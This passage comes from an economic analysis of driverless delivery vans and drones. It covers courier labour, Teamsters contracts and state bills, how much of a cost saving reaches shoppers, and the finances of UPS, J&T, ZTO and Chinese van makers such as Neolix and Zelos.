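Zhao has a commercial interest in selling vans, but some evidence supports the argument. Chinese carriers used vans to cover for workers who went home for the Lunar New Year, and some villages in Xinjiang had too few parcels to cover a driver's wages. It is less clear how common such shortages are. Average hourly earnings in the American courier industry were $25.46 in both June and September 2026. Employers who were desperate for workers would normally have to raise pay, though this is a short period to judge from.

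A courier shortage also depends on working conditions. American courier firms recorded eight injuries or illnesses per 100 full-time workers in 2024. At New York's last-mile depots the rate was 8.3 over three years, more than three times the national average for private employers, and among Amazon's subcontractors it was 9.2. Carriers that struggle to fill such jobs could try to make them safer or better paid before concluding that nobody wants them. But in countries where the working-age population is shrinking, higher pay at one carrier may mostly draw workers from another.

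### What unions and lawmakers have done

The Teamsters, the union that represents UPS drivers, have tried to control automation through their contract with UPS, which runs until 31 July 2028. Its section on technological change requires UPS to notify the union before introducing technology that affects members' work, and entitles members to new work that replaces their own. Members could therefore get the job of supervising a driverless van, but one supervisor may replace several drivers. The contract also doesn't keep parcels at UPS. The union called the company's driver buyouts a breach of the contract, but it couldn't make Amazon send its parcels through UPS.

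The union has also asked state legislatures to require a human on board. California's legislature passed two such bills for autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes), and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in September 2023 and September 2024. The bills would have exempted many small delivery vans, which weigh less than that. A third bill, AB 33, would have banned autonomous vehicles from delivering commercial goods to homes or businesses without a human safety operator. It had not become law by the end of 2025, and if it didn't pass by the end of August 2026, it has to be reintroduced. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so any new bill will go to a different governor. The Teamsters have backed similar proposals in other states, including Massachusetts.

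A requirement of this kind would remove the main reason to buy a driverless van. Based on costs reconstructed from McKinsey's figures, an autonomous van with a €20-an-hour operator on board would cost about 40 percent more per hour than an ordinary van with a courier. Even at Chinese prices, it would cost 4 percent more. The carrier would still save some of the time spent parking and walking back if the operator could get out and deliver parcels while the van drove on to the next stop, but it would save nothing if the operator had to stay in the seat.

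New York City's proposed Delivery Protection Act, which the NYC Comptroller urged the city council to pass, would require last-mile companies to hold a licence and employ their delivery workers directly. The bill is mainly a response to injuries and subcontracting, not to robots, but it would put Amazon's drivers on Amazon's payroll, where any later job losses would be visible. It could also make those losses more likely, because one reason carriers haven't automated is that subcontractors are cheaper.

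## Do shoppers pay less when delivery is automated?

Driverless delivery hasn't yet noticeably lowered prices for shoppers. Delivery has become much more expensive in the United States since 2016. It has become cheaper in China, but most of the fall came before driverless vans were introduced. Even the full cut that McKinsey thought possible would lower the total price of a €50 order by only about 2 percent.

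### The 15 to 20 percent claim

In 2016 McKinsey claimed that a 40 percent saving on the last mile would let carriers cut parcel prices by 15 to 20 percent. The arithmetic is sound, because if the last mile makes up 40 to 50 percent of a parcel's total cost, saving 40 percent of it lowers the total by 16 to 20 percent.

Those are cuts in cost, and the price also includes the carrier's profit. Suppose a carrier charges €5 a parcel and keeps 7 percent as profit, so its cost is €4.65. Cutting that cost by 16 to 20 percent saves 74 to 93 cents. If the carrier passes all of the saving on to the customer, the price falls by 15 to 19 percent. McKinsey's range therefore requires carriers to keep almost none of the saving.

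Total cost falls less if the vans save less than McKinsey expected. It falls by 13 to 17 percent with the one-third saving reconstructed from McKinsey's figures, and by 8 to 10 percent if recipients take five minutes to reach the kerb. The shuttle runs in China save RMB 0.10 to 0.19 a parcel, or 5 to 9 percent of what YTO spends on an average parcel.

These figures apply only to parcels that machines deliver. A carrier that automates a tenth of its deliveries lowers its average cost by at most 2 percent.

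### How much of a saving reaches customers

Pass-through is the share of a cost saving that reaches customers as a lower price. If a carrier saves 80 cents a parcel and charges 20 cents less, pass-through is 25 percent. The share depends on how many carriers compete and whether they all get the saving.

A textbook model shows how much this matters. Suppose n carriers compete by deciding how many parcels to carry, and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. The market price is then:

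(a + C) / (n + 1)

Here a is the lowest price at which nobody would send a parcel, and C is the sum of the carriers' costs per parcel. C falls by €n if all n carriers save €1 per parcel, but by only €1 if just one carrier does.

| Number of carriers | Price cut if all of them save €1 | Price cut if only one saves €1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €0.50 | €0.50 |
| 3 | €0.75 | €0.25 |
| 9 | €0.90 | €0.10 |

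Other assumptions about demand give different numbers, and pass-through can exceed 100 percent. But in this model, a carrier keeps most of the gain while it is the only one with a cheaper method, and customers get more once its rivals have the method too. Pass-through should therefore be higher for vans from Chinese makers, which any carrier can buy, than for Amazon's drones, which serve only Amazon.

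American carriers don't seem to rush to undercut each other. UPS announced an average increase of 5.9 percent for 2026 more than a month after FedEx had announced the same figure, Davis reports in *UPS Matches FedEx with 5.9% General Rate Increase, but Key Differences Emerge*. Rising costs at both companies could also explain the match. Experts cited by Supply Chain Dive blame fast-rising prices for bulky parcels partly on limited competition, and small robots and drones can't carry those parcels.

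Contracts can delay when customers benefit from lower delivery costs. Large retailers negotiate their own rates, and if a contract fixes them for three years, the carrier can keep any saving until renewal. Higher fuel costs reach customers much sooner. FedEx and UPS add a surcharge linked to fuel prices, and the US Postal Service will do the same from January 2027, according to Garland (2026), in *USPS to debut weekly fuel fee in 2027, matching FedEx, UPS practices*. Contract customers may have different terms. Customers benefit from savings on labour only if carriers lower charges other than the fuel surcharge, or raise them more slowly.

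### A €50 order

Suppose a shopper buys €50 of goods and shipping costs €5. A 20 percent cut in the shipping price saves €1.

| How the shopper pays for shipping | Total before | If the shopper gets the whole €1 | If the shopper gets half |
|---|---|---|---|
| A €5 fee on top of the goods | €55 | €54 (1.8% less) | €54.50 (0.9% less) |
| "Free" shipping, included in the €50 price | €50 | €49 (2% less) | €49.50 (1% less) |

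A carrier's saving reaches the shopper only if both the carrier and the retailer pass it on. If automation saves the carrier €1 and each company passes on 75 percent of its saving, the shopper gets 56 cents, or about 1 percent of the €55. When shipping is free, the shopper may not notice even that, because the retailer changes its prices for many other reasons.

Shoppers who pay for delivery by subscription wait longer for any saving. Automation saves the retailer €30 a year on a member who orders 30 times, but the member sees none of it until the retailer lowers the annual fee. The retailer might instead keep the money or spend it on faster delivery.

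When free shipping requires a minimum order, lower delivery costs mostly benefit a few shoppers. Suppose a retailer earns a 10 percent margin on its goods and offers free shipping once that margin covers the delivery cost. If the cost falls from €5 to €4 a parcel, the minimum order falls from €50 to €40. A shopper with a €45 basket no longer pays the €5 fee and saves 10 percent of the €50 total. Someone who always spends €60 saves nothing because their shipping was already free.

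Even if the shopper gets all of the RMB 0.10 to 0.19 saved on the Chinese shuttle runs, a RMB 50 order becomes only 0.2 to 0.4 percent cheaper.

### What American carriers charge

In September 2016, the month McKinsey published its report, UPS announced an average increase of 4.9 percent in its American ground and air rates (Shen, *UPS Is About to Get More Expensive*, 2016). UPS has announced an increase every year since. The ten increases from that one through the increase for 2026 compound to about 71 percent. Consumer prices rose by roughly a third over the same period.

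FedEx raised its prices by 5.9 percent for 2026, its third increase of that size in a row, when inflation was about 2.9 percent, according to Parcel Industry's *Beyond the 5.9%*. At that pace, three to four years of increases would cancel a one-off price cut of 16 to 20 percent.

Carriers also add surcharges to their base rates. In January 2026, FedEx raised its fee for delivering to a home from $6.55 to $6.95 and its extra fee for homes in certain areas from $6.20 to $6.60, Supply Chain Dive reports. Together, the increases add 80 cents to a parcel that incurs both fees, about what McKinsey's price cut would save on a $5 parcel. UPS and FedEx also raised their holiday surcharges for 2026 (Morton, *UPS, FedEx Raise 2026 Holiday Shipping Surcharges*, 2026), and FedEx's schedule runs into mid-January (*Demand surcharges*).

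Increases for individual parcels also differ from the average. Davis calculates that UPS's ground rates rose by 5.56 percent for 2026, with the steepest increases for light parcels and short distances. Drones and robots could most easily make these deliveries.

The Postal Service will raise its domestic parcel prices by an average of 5.9 percent on 17 January 2027, and its surcharge will rise from 8 to 11 percent (Sanders, 2026, *USPS announces shipping price changes for 2027*). If the surcharge applies to the whole price, customers will pay almost 9 percent more. The Postal Service lost $6.5 billion in its 2026 financial year, so it would probably use any savings from automation to reduce its losses before lowering prices.

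Large customers get discounts, so list prices overstate what they pay. Producer price indices are a better guide because they track what carriers receive for comparable services. The index for couriers and express delivery in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Industry* (2026) rose from 100 in December 2003 to 400.75 in May 2026. Prices quadrupled in those 22 years, rising by an average of 6.4 percent a year.

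Courier prices have risen faster lately. A nearly identical Bureau of Labor Statistics series was at 359.7 in October 2025, which implies an increase of about 11 percent over seven months. The series isn't seasonally adjusted, so seasonal changes may distort that figure slightly. Producer prices as a whole rose 6.5 percent in the twelve months to May, according to the bureau's *Producer Price Indexes* (2026). The bureau's index for local messengers and local delivery rose nearly 13 percent in January and then didn't change until April. A broader index, which includes the Postal Service, rose 3.4 percent between June and October, according to the bureau's *Producer Price Index by Commodity* (2026).

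Driverless delivery is too rare for these increases to show whether it lowers prices. If drones carry 0.02 percent of American parcels, making every drone delivery free would lower the average delivery price by about 0.02 percent.

Automated sorting is a better test because UPS uses a lot of it. UPS's chief executive, Carol Tomé, said in October 2026 that the company had "the most automated and efficient network in our history". Its American revenue per parcel was 6.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Post & Parcel's *UPS Q3 reveals "premium growth and greater network efficiency"* (2026). *Georgia-based shipping giant UPS raises outlook, boosts quarterly revenue* (Yamanouchi, 2026) reports that UPS carried fewer packages but charged more for them in every category.

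Part of that rise comes from the parcels UPS gave up. Suppose a carrier delivers 20 parcels at $6 and 80 at $12, an average of $10.80. If it drops ten of the $6 parcels, the average rises 5 percent, to $11.33, though no customer pays more. UPS has been shedding Amazon's parcels, many of which it considered unprofitable, so its prices probably rose by less than 6.1 percent.

UPS may also have had no savings to pass on. Its adjusted American costs rose by about 4 percent while it carried roughly 1.5 percent fewer parcels, so its cost per parcel rose by about 5 percent. That cost might have risen further without the sorting machines, in which case automation would have benefited customers even though their bills went up.

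### Why parcels became cheaper in China

In China, carriers earned an average of about RMB 12.7 a parcel in 2016, RMB 8.0 in 2024 and RMB 7.5 in 2025, based on the State Post Bureau's totals for revenue and volume. The country's many driverless vans probably don't explain most of the fall, because about nine-tenths of it had happened by the end of 2024, when there were just over 6,000 of them.

The vans can't explain the 2025 fall in revenue per parcel either. If they carried 1 percent of parcels and saved RMB 0.10 to 0.19 on each, they lowered the average cost per parcel by less than RMB 0.002. That revenue fell by about RMB 0.50, more than 250 times as much.

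Other explanations fit the timing better. Volume grew more than sixfold, which spread the cost of lorries and hubs over many more parcels. An industry source told Guangming Daily that carriers also kept improving their automated sorting machines over the past decade. Carriers fought a long price war as well. Average revenue also falls when people send more small, cheap parcels and fewer express documents, even if every price stays the same.

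In July 2025 the State Post Bureau publicly opposed "involution", the Chinese term for competition in which companies keep cutting prices and nobody gains. In August, carriers in Guangdong raised their lowest prices by about RMB 0.40 a parcel, to at least RMB 1.40. The increase was two to four times what a van saves per parcel. The YTO outlet in Foshan, a city in Guangdong, also bought its van in August, so a simple before-and-after comparison of prices would make the van appear to have raised them.

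A minimum price also directly limits how much of a cost saving carriers can pass on, because a carrier already charging the minimum can't lower its price when its costs fall. The saving stays with the carrier, its outlets or its couriers. It is less clear how closely carriers keep to the minimum, since Guangming Daily still described this kind of competition as a problem a year later.

### What customers pay for automated delivery

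The driverless service in Qingdao charges RMB 9.9 (about $1.44) for an order within 30 kilometres. Whether this covers the cost depends mostly on distance. The vans have a top speed of 45 km/h and a range of 200 km, according to China Daily. A round trip to a customer 30 km away takes at least 80 minutes, so a van could make at most seven in a ten-hour day, even if recharging took no time. Seven orders a day bring in about RMB 2,080 a month, less than the RMB 2,583 that iResearch estimates a van costs per month. A round trip to a customer 3 km away can take as little as eight minutes, so the nine orders a day needed to cover the van's cost look easy to deliver if there is enough demand. Long trips could also cover the cost if the van carried several orders at once.

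China Daily reports that 432 vans in Shenzhen brought in RMB 8.7 million in September 2025. That is RMB 8.5 a delivery and about RMB 20,000 a van, nearly eight times iResearch's figure for a van's monthly cost. The vans can hardly be that profitable, since some suppliers offer them for less than RMB 2,000 a month. The revenue may include the whole delivery fee rather than just the van's share.

American drone fees are an even poorer guide to costs. In 2025 Amazon charged Prime members $4.99 for a drone delivery and other customers $9.99. Walmart charged $19.99, but delivered free to members of its subscription programme, Walmart+. Barclays put the cost of delivering a meal by robot or drone at $5 to $7 an order, slightly more than Amazon's lower fee. If a drone delivery costs anything like the $62 in the estimate cited by the International Transport Forum, all of these fees are far below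 cost.

Walmart's free deliveries depend on other income. At $5 a flight, a member who orders by drone once a week would cost the company $260 a year, while membership cost $98 in 2025. Walmart also earns money on the goods, and both companies have reason to charge little while customers get used to drones, so these fees are poor evidence that automation has made delivery cheaper.

### Do cheaper and faster deliveries make people buy more?

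Smith and Brynjolfsson (2001) found in *Consumer Decision-Making at an Internet Shopbot* that people comparing book prices online responded about twice as strongly to shipping costs as to the price of the book. These shoppers were looking for the lowest price, so others may care less about shipping costs.

Retailers don't necessarily profit from free shipping. In *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Nonlinear Shipping and Handling Fees on Purchase Incidence and Expenditure Decisions*, Lewis, Singh and Fay (2006) examined an online shop for groceries and household goods. Free shipping raised sales, but the offers lost money because the shop gave up its shipping income and some groups of customers didn't buy more. If automation made each delivery cheaper, some of these offers would become profitable. Shoppers might then get free shipping more often while the standard fee stayed the same.

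Faster delivery has only a small effect on sales. An American clothing retailer opened a second distribution centre, which shortened delivery times in the western states, but it did not announce the change. Fisher, Gallino and Xu (2019), in *The Value of Rapid Delivery in Omnichannel Retailing*, found that online sales there rose by about 1.45 percent for each working day saved. At that rate, night-time shuttle runs that brought parcels half a day sooner would raise sales by about 0.7 percent. The effect might be larger if customers knew about the faster delivery in advance.

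Shoppers may care about reliability as well as speed. In June 2017, a dispute removed SF Express, a carrier known for high-quality service, from Alibaba's shopping platform for 42 hours. *Value of High-Quality Logistics* (Cui, Li and Li, 2020) estimates that sales fell by 14.6 percent during the dispute. Some shoppers may have waited for SF to return, which would make the lasting effect smaller. The estimate still suggests that a carrier could lose more sales through clumsy automated handovers than it gains by charging a lower fee.

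For the €50 order, a €1 cut in shipping lowers the total by 1.8 percent. If each 1 percent off the total brings 2 percent more orders (an illustrative figure), volume grows by 3.6 percent. If shoppers respond to a euro off shipping as they would to two euros off goods, volume grows by about 7 percent. Both increases are far below the two-thirds growth needed to keep every courier employed if labour per parcel fell by 40 percent.

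## Which firms gain or lose revenue?

Driverless vans have so far made little visible difference to any large carrier's revenue or profit. In the United States, Amazon's decision to deliver its own parcels has moved far more business between firms than any machine has. In China, carriers' results depend mainly on prices and on a growing trade in returned goods. The firms that depend on the vans for revenue are their makers, which have probably taken in more money from investors than from customers.

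### What McKinsey forecast for carriers

McKinsey's *Technology delivered*, a 2018 follow-up, put the savings from autonomous delivery in developed economies at €20 billion to €25 billion a year, well above the combined profits of the carriers there. Carriers, vehicle makers, software operators and customers would split the savings, with the largest share going to whoever mastered planning rounds, routing vehicles and managing fleets.

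The €25 billion in annual savings would require very wide adoption. If an autonomous van cuts the courier cost of €1.50 per parcel by a third, it saves 50 cents. Reaching the total would then take 50 billion automated deliveries a year, more than twice the number of parcels Americans received in 2025.

McKinsey had also become more cautious about timing. It now expected vans that follow a courier down the street within three to five years, and vans without staff in five to ten years (2023 to 2028). It expected robots to bring parcels to the door only after 2030.

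McKinsey wrote that established carriers could control the bulk of parcels, "75 to 80 percent of the 2025 volume". The figure most obviously means the carriers' share of all parcels, which would leave 20 to 25 percent for newcomers. It may instead mean the size of the market outside same-day and instant delivery, which McKinsey had forecast in 2016 would make up 20 to 25 percent of the total. In that case, McKinsey expected that carriers could control most of the ordinary market but didn't give an exact share.

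Taken at face value, the forecast was somewhat too high for the United States. Amazon's carriers deliver nearly 20 million packages a day there, or 22 to 32 percent of the 2025 volume, depending on whether they do so five or seven days a week. Regional firms and start-ups carried another 8 percent. That leaves UPS, FedEx and the Postal Service with 60 to 70 percent. McKinsey expected some very large retailers to start delivering in selected dense cities, but Amazon expanded far beyond that.

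Newcomers also didn't need driverless vehicles to win customers. J&T entered the Chinese market in March 2020 and carried 11.6 percent of the country's parcels in the first half of 2026, according to J&T Global Express' *Unaudited Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026). It had already won most of that share by the end of 2024, when, an insider told Lu, it had only 218 driverless vans.

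### Why revenue and profit can move in opposite directions

When competition forces carriers to pass on a saving, their revenue falls even if their profit doesn't. Suppose a carrier charges €5 a parcel and spends €4.65. Automation then saves every carrier 80 cents a parcel, and volume stays the same.

| Share of the saving passed on | New price | Change in revenue | Profit per parcel | Profit margin |
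|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €5.00 | 0% | €1.15 | 23% |
| Half | €4.60 | −8% | €0.75 | 16% |
| All | €4.20 | −16% | €0.35 | 8% |
| 125 percent, in a price war | €4.00 | −20% | €0.15 | 4% |

If the carrier passes on the whole saving to customers, its profit per parcel stays the same, but its margin rises from 7 to 8 percent because the price is lower. It would need to deliver 19 percent more parcels to keep its revenue steady. So a carrier that reports a higher margin after automating may not be making more profit.

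J&T went through something like the price war in the last row, though automated vans had little to do with it. In the first half of 2025, its cost per parcel fell by 10.3 percent in China and 16.7 percent in South-East Asia, according to The Bamboo Works' *J&T is a delivery company*. Yet Quartr's *J&T Global Express (1519) Q4 2025 TU earnings summary* reports that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, fell from 11.0 to 9.8 percent. Prices must have fallen faster than costs unless J&T had shifted towards less profitable markets, but it grew fastest in South-East Asia, where margins are higher.

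A year later, J&T's cost per parcel rose from $0.35 to $0.38, but its revenue per parcel rose more, from $0.39 to $0.44. Its gross margin reached 13.2 percent, higher than in the previous year, when costs had fallen. J&T Global Express attributes the higher revenue to growth outside China and less intense price competition within China. Part of the increase in dollar terms also comes from a stronger yuan.

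### What the carriers earned in 2026

| Carrier and period | Revenue | Parcels | Operating margin | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPS in the United States, third quarter | $14.9 billion (+4.5%) | 3.3% fewer a day | 6.1% | 4.2% |
| ZTO, third quarter | RMB 14.4 billion (+21.0%) | 10.2 billion (+7.0%) | 20.7% | 20.3% |
| J&T, first half | $7.7 billion (+39.5%) | 17.5 billion (+25.1%) | 5.6% | 2.3% |
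| JD Logistics, first half | RMB 124.7 billion (+26.5%) | | 2.5% | 2.1% |

The UPS figures come from Post & Parcel, except for the fall in volume, which comes from *United Parcel Service (UPS) Q3 2026 Earnings* (Pham, 2026). Volume fell less over the whole quarter, possibly because the quarter had an extra working day. The other figures come from J&T's filing, ZTO Express' *2026年第三季度未经审计财务业绩公告* (2026) and JD Logistics' *ANNOUNCEMENT OF THE RESULTS* (2026).

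All four margins rose, but the companies do such different work that there is little to learn from comparing them. ZTO earned only RMB 1.38 a parcel in the third quarter (陈, 2026, *中通快递第三季度市占率升至20.1%*), while Chinese carriers as a whole earned about RMB 7.7 a parcel in the first half of the year. ZTO mostly sorts parcels and hauls them between cities. Thousands of independent partner firms collect and deliver them, and most of the money for that work does not pass through ZTO's accounts. JD Logistics also runs warehouses and delivers restaurant meals.

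ZTO's results show that revenue can be a poor guide to profit. Its revenue rose by RMB 2.5 billion over the year, largely because it handled more returns for online shops. But it paid RMB 1.7 billion more to the partners who collect and deliver for these direct customers, and its operating profit rose by less than RMB 0.6 billion. Net profit rose by 1.4 percent, though a large tax refund had inflated the previous year's figure.

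ZTO's profits had grown faster earlier in the year. In the second quarter of 2026, its adjusted net income rose 50.3 percent to RMB 3.1 billion, while it carried 6.5 percent more parcels (ZTO Express, *ZTO Reports Second Quarter 2026 Unaudited Financial Results*, 2026). In 2025, it carried 38.5 billion parcels and had an adjusted net income of RMB 9.5 billion, or about RMB 0.25 per parcel (ZTO Express, *Full Year Adjusted Net Income Reached RMB9.5 Billion*, 2026).

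### Parcels that retailers deliver themselves

UPS is the clearest case of a carrier that lost business to a retailer's own network. It planned to give up two million Amazon parcels a day. Walmart and Amazon together deliver less than 1 percent of that number by drone each day.

Losing these parcels seems to have made UPS more profitable. Its American operating profit rose from $603 million to $906 million; excluding items UPS treats as exceptional, it rose 14 percent. Reuters' *UPS raises annual forecasts as higher-margin parcels drive quarterly profit beat* (2026) links the improvement to fewer low-margin deliveries for Amazon and says FedEx has a similar strategy. An analyst quoted in the article instead credits higher American volumes, which is hard to reconcile with a 3.3 percent fall in volume.

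A retailer's delivery network can also compete for other companies' parcels. JD Logistics began as the delivery arm of the online retailer JD.com, but customers outside the group, including merchants on JD.com's marketplace, now supply 69 percent of its revenue. Some of its recent growth comes from services other than parcel delivery, since it took on full-time meal couriers and bought a local delivery business in 2025.

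Driverless vehicles could later strengthen retailers that deliver their own parcels, such as Amazon. Amazon can keep what it saves on a delivery or use it to lower its own prices, whereas a carrier may have to pass its savings on to the retailer when their contract comes up for renewal. McKinsey also thought that cheap autonomous vehicles would help small newcomers by making a dense network less important. But the Chinese vans have a low cost per parcel only when they are full, which suggests that a dense network would still matter.

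### What Chinese filings say about the vans

None of the Chinese carriers' results gives a saving per parcel from driverless vans. J&T Global Express comes closest, crediting the vans in its filing with "enabling more effective control of comprehensive costs" but giving no amount. It subsidises its local partners to use them and had more than 1,900 by the end of June 2026, 87 percent more than six months earlier. Over the year, J&T's cost of collecting and delivering a parcel rose from $0.23 to $0.24, mainly because more of its parcels were in countries where that work costs more.

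By a rough calculation, the vans saved too little to make a noticeable difference to J&T's profit. If all 1,900 had worked every day of the half-year and each had carried 100 parcels a day, like ZTO's, they would have moved 34 million parcels. At RMB 0.10 to 0.19 a parcel, that would have saved at most about $1 million, while J&T's gross profit rose by $476 million. Even if each van had carried 1,700 parcels a day, like those at the Yunda outlet in Yueyang, they would have saved no more than $17 million, and part of that would have gone to the partners.

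ZTO Express reports that its transport cost per parcel fell 5.9 percent, or RMB 0.02, in the third quarter despite higher diesel prices. The company credits larger volumes and better route planning, which filled its lorries more fully. The figure covers only trips between sorting centres, so it excludes vans that run from partners' outlets to pick-up stations.

In 2025, ZTO cut its combined cost of transport and sorting by RMB 0.06 a parcel. Management attributed the cut to standardised operations, according to StatementDog's *ZTO Express (Cayman) Inc (ZTO) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. This saved about RMB 2.3 billion across 38.5 billion parcels. ZTO's 2,000 vans could have saved its partners about RMB 14 million if each handled 100 parcels a day.

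JD Logistics has "thousands of unmanned vehicles" in more than 20 provinces and says that running them at night unlocks "further efficiency potential", but again gives no figure. SF Holding (2026), the parent of SF Express, reports a 7.4 percent gain in sorting efficiency and 1.5 fewer working hours a day per person. It attributes these gains to all its equipment together, including warehouse robots and self-driving lorries, so the vans' contribution is unknown.

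### How van makers earn their money

A maker can sell a van outright, usually with several years of driving software included in the price, or charge monthly for both. A Neolix manager told Lu that makers introduced monthly billing for customers who couldn't easily pay up front.

Monthly billing moves much of the financial burden from the customer to the maker. In Juye, Neolix's X6 costs RMB 2,600 a month, which adds up to RMB 124,800 over four years. That is almost the same as the price of buying it outright, so the customer pays no interest. If Neolix's cost of capital is 5 percent a year, those payments are worth about RMB 113,000 on the day it delivers the van. The hardware costs just under RMB 100,000, so Neolix needs more than three years of payments to recover that alone. It also has to cover maintenance and insurance.

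This helps explain why the makers need so much capital. Neolix raised nearly $400 million in its October 2026 round, according to Browning, and has more than 30,000 vans in operation. Its total funding of $1.4 billion is about RMB 310,000 per van, two and a half times the X6's price. Neolix hasn't spent all of it, and much of it pays for software that future vans will also use. But the company will have to sell many more vans, or earn more on each, before it can rely on revenue instead of investment.

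Neolix's rival Zelos has raised at least $700 million, including $400 million in its Series B and more than $300 million in a later round. Bai reports in *China Post orders record 7,000 driverless vans, Zelostech takes lead* that Zelos has more than 70 percent of the Chinese market for driverless logistics vehicles. That can't be a share of all the vans in use, since Zelos and Neolix each had about 10,000 around the time of China Post's order.

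China Post's express arm ordered those 7,000 vans for delivery over four years. More than 100 firms bid, and Zelos expects to manage about half of the new capacity. At RMB 125,000 each, the vans would cost about RMB 875 million, or $130 million, in total. Bai calls it the world's largest order for autonomous delivery vehicles. Zelos's factories can build 45,000 vans a year, so half the order, or 875 vans a year, would take them about one week each year at full capacity. Makers with that much spare capacity have a strong reason to cut prices.

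For now, the courier outlets that use driverless vans seem to get most of the benefit. Liu's article on the vans gives a rough industry estimate that each last-mile van saves about RMB 5,000 a month in wages. In iResearch's comparison, the van's extra cost is only RMB 350 a month, so the outlet at first keeps more than nine-tenths of the saved wages. The courier company's headquarters may later take some of that money by cutting the outlet's delivery fee. Across all last-mile vans in China, the saved wages come to about €270 million a year, around 1 percent of the savings that McKinsey forecast for developed economies.

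### What the vans earn in Shenzhen

Lu reports that Shenzhen's 320 driverless vans handled 900,000 orders of parcels and fresh produce in August 2025, and that the city's industry association put the commercial value of those orders at RMB 7.6 million. That comes to RMB 8.4 an order and about RMB 24,000 a van for the month.

This is an estimate of value, not profit, and it probably covers each whole delivery, including the parts the van doesn't do. The September figures for Shenzhen give almost the same amount per order, which suggests that the association multiplies the number of orders by a standard price.

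The same work is worth far less if we value it at what it would cost with a driver. A well-filled van with a driver costs up to RMB 0.32 a parcel. At that rate, the 2,800 orders that each Shenzhen van carried in August were worth only RMB 900, about a third of the van's monthly cost. To break even, each order has to be worth about RMB 0.92 to whoever pays for the van. Produce and urgent orders may well be worth that much, but an ordinary parcel going to a pick-up station is only if the alternative is a half-empty van with a driver.

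### Fixed costs and dependence on suppliers

A carrier that replaces workers with machines has fewer costs it can cut when business is slow. UPS planned to hire 100,000 seasonal workers for the 2026 holidays, according to *UPS CFO on the strategic overhaul behind a $22.9 billion quarter* (Estrada, 2026). It can let those workers go in January, but if it instead bought enough automated vans to handle the December peak, it would still be paying for them after demand fell.

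An autonomous van's saving depends on how many hours it works each year. Based on costs reconstructed from McKinsey's figures, it saves about a third at 2,200 hours. If the work shrinks to 1,500 hours, and the carrier pays couriers only for the hours they work while each van's annual cost stays the same, the saving falls to 13 percent, and below about 1,200 hours the courier is cheaper.

Chinese outlets face less of this risk because a van costs only RMB 2,600 a month, less than a salaried driver even if the van stands idle for half the month. If the outlet pays its driver by the parcel, the saving depends on volume. At RMB 0.20 a parcel, an outlet with 30,000 parcels a month pays the driver RMB 6,000, and a van saves it more than half of that. With 10,000 parcels, the driver costs RMB 2,000, so the van is RMB 600 more expensive.

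Slower growth makes half-empty vans more likely. China's parcel volume grew by only about 3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, judging by ZTO's statement that its own volume grew 7.0 percent, 4.1 points more than the industry's. An outlet that signed a four-year contract expecting 10 percent growth a year would have planned for 46 percent more parcels by the end, but at 3 percent a year it would get only 13 percent more.

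Large outlets can manage these risks better. Li Li's courier outlet has 35 vans, so it can move them between routes or return a few when contracts end, which an outlet with one van cannot do. This may partly explain why J&T's partners bought fewer vans than headquarters wanted. According to Lu, J&T had 900 vans in September 2025 and planned to add 3,000 that year, but the company reported only 1,000 at the end of the year.

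An outlet that buys a van also depends on the manufacturer, whose software drives the van and whose staff often supervise and repair it. If an outlet pays RMB 100,000 for a van with five years of software, and the manufacturer goes out of business after two, the outlet loses RMB 60,000 of the purchase price unless someone else can run the van. Such a failure could well happen in a market where some suppliers bid below break-even.

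Big companies protect themselves by investing in van makers. SF Express backs Rino.ai, and Alibaba's logistics company, Cainiao, agreed in January 2026 to invest in Zelos and merge its own self-driving unit into it. Browning reports that an Alibaba fund also took part in Neolix's October funding round. Carriers that compete with Cainiao may therefore have to buy their vans from a company it partly owns. Small outlets can't buy shares in their suppliers, so their best protection is probably to rent vans monthly on short contracts, even if that costs more than buying.
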